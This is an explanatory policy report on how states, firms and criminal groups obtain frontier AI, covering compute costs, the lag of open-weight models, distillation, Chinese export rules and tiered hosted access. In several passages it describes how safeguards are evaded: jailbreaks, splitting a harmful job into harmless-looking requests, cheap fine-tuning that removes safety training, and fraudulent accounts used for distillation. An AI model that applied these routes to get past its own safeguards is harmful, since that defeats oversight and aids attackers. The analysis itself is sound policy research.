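# How smaller and non-state actors get access to frontier AI, and whether controls can limit it

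## What do smaller actors need from outside suppliers?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. General capability means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, explaining a blood test and drafting a contract. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls such systems general-purpose AI. The frontier moves every few months. In September 2026, *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by the research group Epoch AI, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on a combined index of capability tests, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

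Only a few firms, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can train a frontier model. Everyone else must get the capability from a supplier, meaning a firm or state that provides the model, the computing power or the chips. A "smaller actor" is any state, firm, university or group that cannot train a frontier model itself. A smaller actor that is not a government is a non-state actor, whether it is a university or an extortion gang.

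### Training, inference and weights

A model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that start out more or less random. In training, engineers run text through the model, measure the error in its prediction of each next word, and have their computers adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions.

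Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. It uses the model's weights without changing them. A single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training does, but the cost recurs with every question, so total spending on inference is of the same order as spending on training. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

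Smaller actors can use frontier AI only because training is separate from inference. The developer pays for training once, and anyone who later obtains the weights, or access to a machine that holds them, pays only for inference. Kyle Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution essay, that several hundred dollars buys the use of models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

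Training and inference both require computing power, or "compute", which comes from AI chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, now the industry's standard for comparison, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. Each draws about 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling.

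*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes chips from data, algorithms and trained models, and most proposals for controlling access rely on this distinction. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has them can copy them without depriving the original holder of them. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a seller can refuse to supply them.

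### What it costs to build a frontier model

*The price of the frontier*, a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's records, puts the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such estimates are rough. Stanford HAI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing how much training data they used and how long training took for several of their largest systems.

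The final training run is also the smaller part of a developer's spending on research compute. Before that run, the developer pays for experiments at various scales, machine-written training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese firms, using totals from the firms' stock-market filings. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, roughly 23 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, roughly 12 percent of it on final runs.

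Those two firms show how small a model developer's budget can be. Both firms trained and released their own models on less than a twentieth of OpenAI's 2024 budget, and by October 2026 Z.ai had the strongest openly downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Followers may be able to skip much of the experimenting because the leaders have already found out what works. If so, a follower should spend a larger share of its money on final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

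Spending at the frontier has since grown much larger. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Both totals include inference for paying customers, so they overstate the cost of producing one model.

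Buying the equipment outright is even harder. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI's rented fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so owning that much capacity would cost a newcomer about $72 billion up front, more than the yearly economic output of many countries. The newcomer would also need researchers. In an older Epoch AI breakdown of development costs, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total.

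### Who holds the compute

Analysts measure the world's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. This allows comparison across chips but ignores differences in how well they perform on real work. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's stock at that point, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but this estimate excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

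AI compute is also concentrated in a few countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites Oxford researchers' finding that only 32 countries host the kind of data centers that advanced AI requires. American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organisations use for AI work.

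Model production is concentrated where the hardware is. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. The United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five, and France, Canada and the United Kingdom one each.

Large AI developers also depend on outside suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory, most of it from three companies, and lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The difference is that smaller actors have less bargaining power. Anthropic can make cloud companies compete for its business, while a ministry in a country with no large data center usually accepts the terms it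 is offered.

The largest frontier developers leave some compute for others. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to advertising and recommendation systems, developers with less compute, and people running downloaded models, subject to any government limits on chip sales and cloud rental.

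### Who the recipients are

Firms and universities mostly want a capable model at a tolerable price, and many can do without the very best. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*, a newsletter article of September 2026, cites figures from the finance company Ramp in which the share of AI spending that went to frontier models fell from 53 to 45 percent in a single month, as buyers moved to cheaper ones. Universities often also need access to the model itself, because researchers who study how a model works have to examine and alter its internals, which they can't do through a connection to somebody else's server.

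Small and middle-sized states have budgets, lawyers and diplomats, and they can sign contracts that no private group could. They want AI for tax offices and hospitals, and also for intelligence and defence. Unlike a small business, a state that uses AI for intelligence or defence has to worry that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, might cut off the service.

An armed group's access to frontier AI depends almost entirely on whether it has a state sponsor. A sponsor can buy chips or open accounts in its own name and pass the results along, so the restrictions that matter are those on the sponsor. A group without a sponsor can get only what is available to any consumer or sold on illicit markets.

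Criminal groups want money. Like a legitimate business, they will pay for a better model as long as it earns more than it costs, and they have practice posing as one. Terrorist groups want harm and attention. A single success may be enough for them, so a supplier that closes their account afterwards has acted too late. These categories are not always distinct. Qi Haotian, in a reply to Chan, observes that private companies, platforms and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use, and that models, talent and cloud services move across borders among them.

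### Four forms of supply

Outside suppliers provide access to AI in four forms, which differ in what the supplier can refuse and what it can later take back. A hosted model stays on servers that its supplier controls, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in mid-2026. Rented compute is time on chips in another company's data center, where the customer runs whatever model it brings. The fourth form is possession of the chips themselves.

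| Form of supply | Can the supplier see the use? | Can it end the use? | Can the recipient copy or pass on what it got? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Yes. Every request and answer passes through its servers. | Yes, at once, by closing the account. | The model, no. The answers, yes, and it may share or resell its access. |
| Downloaded weights | No. | No. A licence can forbid some uses, but only a court can enforce it. | Yes, without limit and at almost no cost. |
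| Rented compute | In part: who pays, how many chips and for how long, but usually not the content of the work. | Yes, by closing the account. | The chips, no. Any model or data it has stored there, yes. |
| Owned chips | No, once the chips have left its hands. | Hardly. It can refuse repairs, updates and further sales. | It can resell or lend the chips but cannot duplicate them. |

As an example of the first row, suppose a bookkeeping firm in Accra wants GPT-6 Astra to check its clients' invoices. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Big Technology. At those prices, checking five million tokens of invoices and getting back one million tokens of comments would cost the firm $100. All of that text goes through servers that OpenAI controls, where software can scan it for signs of misuse. If OpenAI closes the account,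 the firm's next request fails and it has no copy of the model to use instead, though it keeps the comments it has already received.

Those saved answers are the weakness in this row, because a customer who collects enough of them can use them to train another model, a method called distillation. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. MiniMax may have gained a good part of Claude's capabilities even though the weights never left Anthropic's control.

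Hosted use through a programming interface was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, accounting for 45 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count. Recipients can also combine forms of access. A group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips has two suppliers, and neither can see its activity as fully as OpenAI can see that of the firm in Accra. The model's developer sees none of it, and the cloud company sees only that a customer is paying and how many chips are in use.

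For the same reason, observers disagree about how easy AI is to detect. Michael O'Hanlon, in another reply to Chan, argues that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large and distinctive physical footprint. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a useful point of control partly because it is detectable, since large-scale work takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. O'Hanlon's point applies to a small group running a finished model, which is all most smaller actors do, while Sastry and colleagues' point applies to training a new one.

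### Why access is contested

One argument for wide access is that more people would benefit from AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, but that its use is very uneven. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. Qi Haotian warns that rules focused on containment can raise the entry barrier for late-developing economies and widen that gap.

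Smaller actors also need capable models for defence. A hospital or a small country's power company is a target for hackers, and a capable model can help it find the holes in its own network before an intruder does. Qi adds that many developing countries are heavily exposed to cybercrime and have limited means to respond. Withholding the best models from them would not make them less attractive targets.

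But anyone can buy the same model for the same few hundred dollars. Chan lists what malicious groups might do with it: search networks for flaws at great speed, impersonate a victim's colleagues, get expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, or fly drones that pick their own targets. Bengio and colleagues gather firmer evidence for some of these uses than for others. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI for hacking. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish that a novice could succeed.

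Helpful and harmful requests are often identical. A request to find the weak points in a hospital's server reads the same whether it comes from the hospital's own technician or from a gang that plans to lock the files and demand a ransom. To serve the technician and refuse the gang, a supplier has to know something about who is asking, and it has no chance to find out when users run the model from downloaded weights.

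## How close to the frontier do downloadable models come?

The amount of capability already outside suppliers' control depends on how good the best open-weight models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time between a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from a little over three months to about ten months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

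### The lag on general tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and did not count the closed model as clearly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required them to have a higher score outright.

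Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing firm Moonshot AI released in April 2026, shows why the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released November 2025). Under the strict rule, it had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro. Under the generous rule, it can also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because each score has an error margin of several points.

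A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has advanced in that time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied a similar method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2.

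Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, and suspects that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks to estimate the lag at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. All these figures leave out models that the leading firms have built but not released, so open models are further behind the best model in existence than the figures show.

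The same doubt applies to the newest large release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November 2026. In the company's own tests, it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures work through a computer's command line, against 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they did in more than 17,500 working sessions with real users, taking into account complaints, corrections and failed commands. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first there among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall. Real sessions are harder to train for than a published test, so the Agent Arena ranking is probably a better guide to everyday use.

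Even so, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges the downloadable models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 good enough for many of the programming and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. It contrasts them with R1, the model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek that caused a sensation in January 2025 but that, in the paper's view, nobody used for valuable work.

### The lag in cyber skills

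General indexes are a poor measure of any one dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

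The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, graded from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models of four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and then stopped making progress. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and alarms that a well-run company network would have.

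Other measurements give similar results. A Lyptus Research study with 291 tasks put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber skills at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. These results don't show whether the gap is still closing, because each group uses its own tests. AISI adds that its closest matches were with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had recorded.

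Part of the cyber lag may now be deliberate. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On one of the company's internal tests, the released model solved 81 percent of problems, and a version without the restriction solved 90.5 percent. The reduction is modest, and a model some months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

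### Who publishes the leading models, and why

Nearly all the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese: Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's V4 series. Tencent, Meituan and MiniMax have also released large models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads in total. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one firm's servers may fetch the same file many times.

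American firms including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also publish weights, as does Mistral in France. But Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a guide from December 2025, rated none of that year's Western releases as highly as the top Chinese ones. Meta had been the main American exception with its Llama models, but in April 2026 it switched to a closed model, Muse Spark, partly because other laboratories had used Llama's design without authorisation, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026).

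Giving away a model that cost many millions of dollars makes commercial sense for a company behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese firms traded revenue for worldwide adoption, brand recognition and trust. They also still sell services related to their free models. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) lists hosted inference, platforms for AI agents and customising models for clients. Most customers don't want to run a huge model themselves, and some will pay its maker to do it.

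Downloadable models often come with conditions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot also sold hosted access for about twelve days before it published the weights. Alibaba has not published the weights of some of its largest models.

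### What it takes to run one

The memory needed to hold a model is its number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly train with 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Users often round each parameter to 4 bits (half a byte), which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with one trillion parameters then takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). It fits on a server with eight 80 GB data-center chips, which has 640 GB in total. The remaining 140 GB holds the text being processed, and long documents or many simultaneous users fill it quickly.

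| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 35-billion version | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-center chip with 80 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | One eight-chip server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three eight-chip servers |

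Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Like most large models now, it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network and skips the rest. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parts, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the single server costs $24 an hour and the three servers for Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $72, or about $52,000 for a month of continuous use. Moonshot sells hosted access to the same model at $10 per million output tokens, so $72 would buy 7.2 million, ignoring the smaller charge for input. Renting servers therefore saves money only for a user who needs at least about 2,000 output tokens per second, around the clock. Hosted access is cheaper for nearly every smaller actor,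 so the reasons to run a private copy are confidentiality, control over the model and, for some, concealment.

Hosted open-weight models also cost less than the closed models they match. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. However, DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

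In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A later example is the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table. Epoch AI scored its hosted version, from February 2026, at 144.9 on the Capabilities Index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, which scored 144.7. The Qwen score has a wide uncertainty range, from 141 to 151, and rounding the weights to fit the card may lower it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model from April 2026, scored 159 in the same data.

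### How distillation shortens the lag

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model (the student) first sends a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The developer then discards the bad answers, which is easy when software can check them, for example by running tests on a program.

In training, the student reads each prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. For every token the training software computes a penalty:

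penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote)

The penalty is 2.3 if the student gave that token a probability of 10 percent, and 0.7 if it gave 50 percent. The software adjusts the student's weights to lower the average penalty over millions of answers, and the student gradually learns to work through problems the way the teacher does.

With distillation, the student's developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive experiments that showed the teacher's developer how to make a model plan a long task or recover from its own mistakes. The student learns from finished examples of that behaviour instead. It still needs a capable base model to learn from them, and its developer has to pay for the training that produces one.

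In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run campaigns to distill Claude, together drawing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax's campaign was the largest. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total was about 32 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what a leading model is trained on. That much text would cost $1.6 million at GPT-6 Astra's output price. Even a very large campaign is therefore cheap, and it can shape a model's behavior without supplying most of its knowledge.

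In April 2026, the White House's science and technology office took up the complaint in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information with the affected developers. H.R. 8283, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have the government identify the foreign firms responsible and would allow sanctions against them. Developers' own countermeasures have caused friction. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code from July 10, after a software developer found code in it that checked whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

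How much of China's progress comes from distillation is in dispute. The reported campaigns show that several firms thought distillation was worth the effort, and models learn skills such as programming and tool use well from examples. But the sizes of the reported campaigns do not match the models' rankings. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and the three firms it named did not include Z.ai, whose models led the cyber tests in 2026. This is weak evidence against a large role for distillation, because undetected campaigns could explain the mismatch.

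Chinese firms have also made technical advances of their own. DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design lowered the cost of inference, and Moonshot credits a new architecture and better training methods with raising its computing efficiency by 250 percent. On some of Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat the models it was probably distilled from, which is hard to explain by copying. Most plausibly, distillation saves a competent laboratory some months and does much less for a weak one.

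### The argument over open release

Publishing weights is irreversible. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer see or stop the use of that copy, investigate abuse of it, or correct its faults. They would leave small educational models open to everyone but keep frontier weights off public download. Only vetted organisations would have access to frontier models, through systems that record their use.

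Safeguards also hold up poorly after release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how the altered copies that others make and share will behave. In AISI's tests, the safeguards of the newest open-weight models barely hindered testers even without such alterations.

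In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) responds that closed models have the same weakness. He cites Qi and colleagues, who weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by customising it with ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Toh and Jain acknowledge this kind of attack but argue that a host can detect it and close the account, which nobody can do to a downloaded copy. Their argument is stronger on this point, but Gomes is more persuasive about what happens after a ban. If lawful users cannot get open weights, he expects many to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where regulators would see less than they do now.

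Downloadable models most clearly benefit users whom the large developers neglect. Researchers can adapt an open model to a language with few speakers, as a Singaporean project did when it adapted Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asia. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines. Security teams can study and modify a model on their own systems without depending on a few closed providers. No supplier can alter or retire a copy that a user already holds, which matters to any state that fears losing access.

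*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts most of both lists, but adds that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that well-resourced actors pose most of the misuse risk. That holds for a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is less reassuring for GLM-5.2, which fits on one rented server, and not reassuring at all for next year's small models.

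Both sides of the debate have commercial interests, though these don't settle which side is right. Z.ai, a leading publisher of open weights, co-wrote that framework. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes a critic who argued that the heads of American laboratories would be unlikely to lobby against open-weight models unless they feared the competition.

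Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that withholding the best closed models achieves little because freely available models are so close behind. AISI concludes from similar facts that a few months' delay gives defenders who have the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else can look for them. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to install fixes.

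### China's own restrictions

Since most leading open-weight models come from China, Chinese export policy could reduce the supply more than any American rule. In mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting domestic technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that curbs could undermine Beijing's offer of open models to poorer countries as a development tool.

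China's draft export controls, published on October 16, cover 23 AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), a large model would need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's top ten on certain measures. Training on data that the state classes as important could also trigger the rule. The parameter threshold would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about a seventeenth of the 10^26-operation threshold.

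The ministry's stated reasons include the risk that non-state actors would use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. Yet the draft would restrict open release less than its thresholds suggest. It exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. It also doesn't cover people abroad using a model hosted in China, even if the model's weights are controlled. If the ministry were strict about licences, foreign users could still use the newest Chinese models but could no longer download them.

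The requirement that firms register before exporting any listed technology took effect at once. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later, while the ministry was still taking comments. The rules were still a draft on November 17, when the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal published its analysis of them, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). So far the ministry has required firms to register their open releases but has not stopped the leading releases.

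## Who can be refused a model that runs on its maker's servers?

The supplier of a hosted model can refuse a user at the start or withdraw access later. It has several ways to do this, and each blocks a different kind of user.

### Where a host can refuse a user

A new customer normally gives an email address and a payment method. This requirement keeps out people without an internationally accepted card, most of whom are harmless, but it hardly slows organised groups. The operators of the fraudulent accounts used in the distillation campaigns against Claude all got past it.

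Hosts also limit service by country. Some reserve the right to change their list of supported regions mid-contract, according to Solicitors Journal (2026). An account that connects from outside the supported regions risks a ban, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. These rules are effective against organisations that trade under their own names, such as a bank whose lawyers won't let it misstate its ownership, but not against users who connect through a permitted country or buy through a front company.

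Anthropic asks for a physical government ID and a live selfie for certain features. This check makes it hard to open accounts in bulk, since each one needs a document and a matching face. It doesn't stop a real person with a clean record and bad intentions, and it reveals little about who is behind a business account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, notes that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Their staff, who may be of any nationality, may use the model without logging in to it.

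Filters then check what users ask for. Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. On Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, they cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that someone who gets slightly past them then reaches only harmless material.

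Filters stop novices, but they also block many honest security workers. More skilled users may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks no model can be fully immune.

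An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless, so hosts search for patterns across many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and related models for 30 days for this purpose, though it exempts some organisations. Monitoring works best against people who use a service long enough to leave a pattern. The host can suspend an account as soon as it notices one, but suspension hurts a business that has built its work around the model far more than it hurts a group with another account ready.

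### Tiered access in 2026

A filter can't distinguish a hospital technician from an extortion gang if both send the same request. Tiered access tries to solve this by vetting users first and relaxing the filters for those who pass. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners.

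On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use.

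Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others spent the next two months lobbying for admission. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a power company in a country of five million could hardly affect that many, however exposed the company was.

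Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how it had applied its standard. They included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By then about 200 organisations had access. In announcing the expansion, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

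OpenAI instead took applications for its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which had three levels in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a known flaw in some web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. The same model will write the code for a vetted defender to use on a test system, but won't run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, will write the code and run it against a live address. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled.

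The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, which doesn't relax the filters on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Red is for approved businesses. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee admission to either tier.

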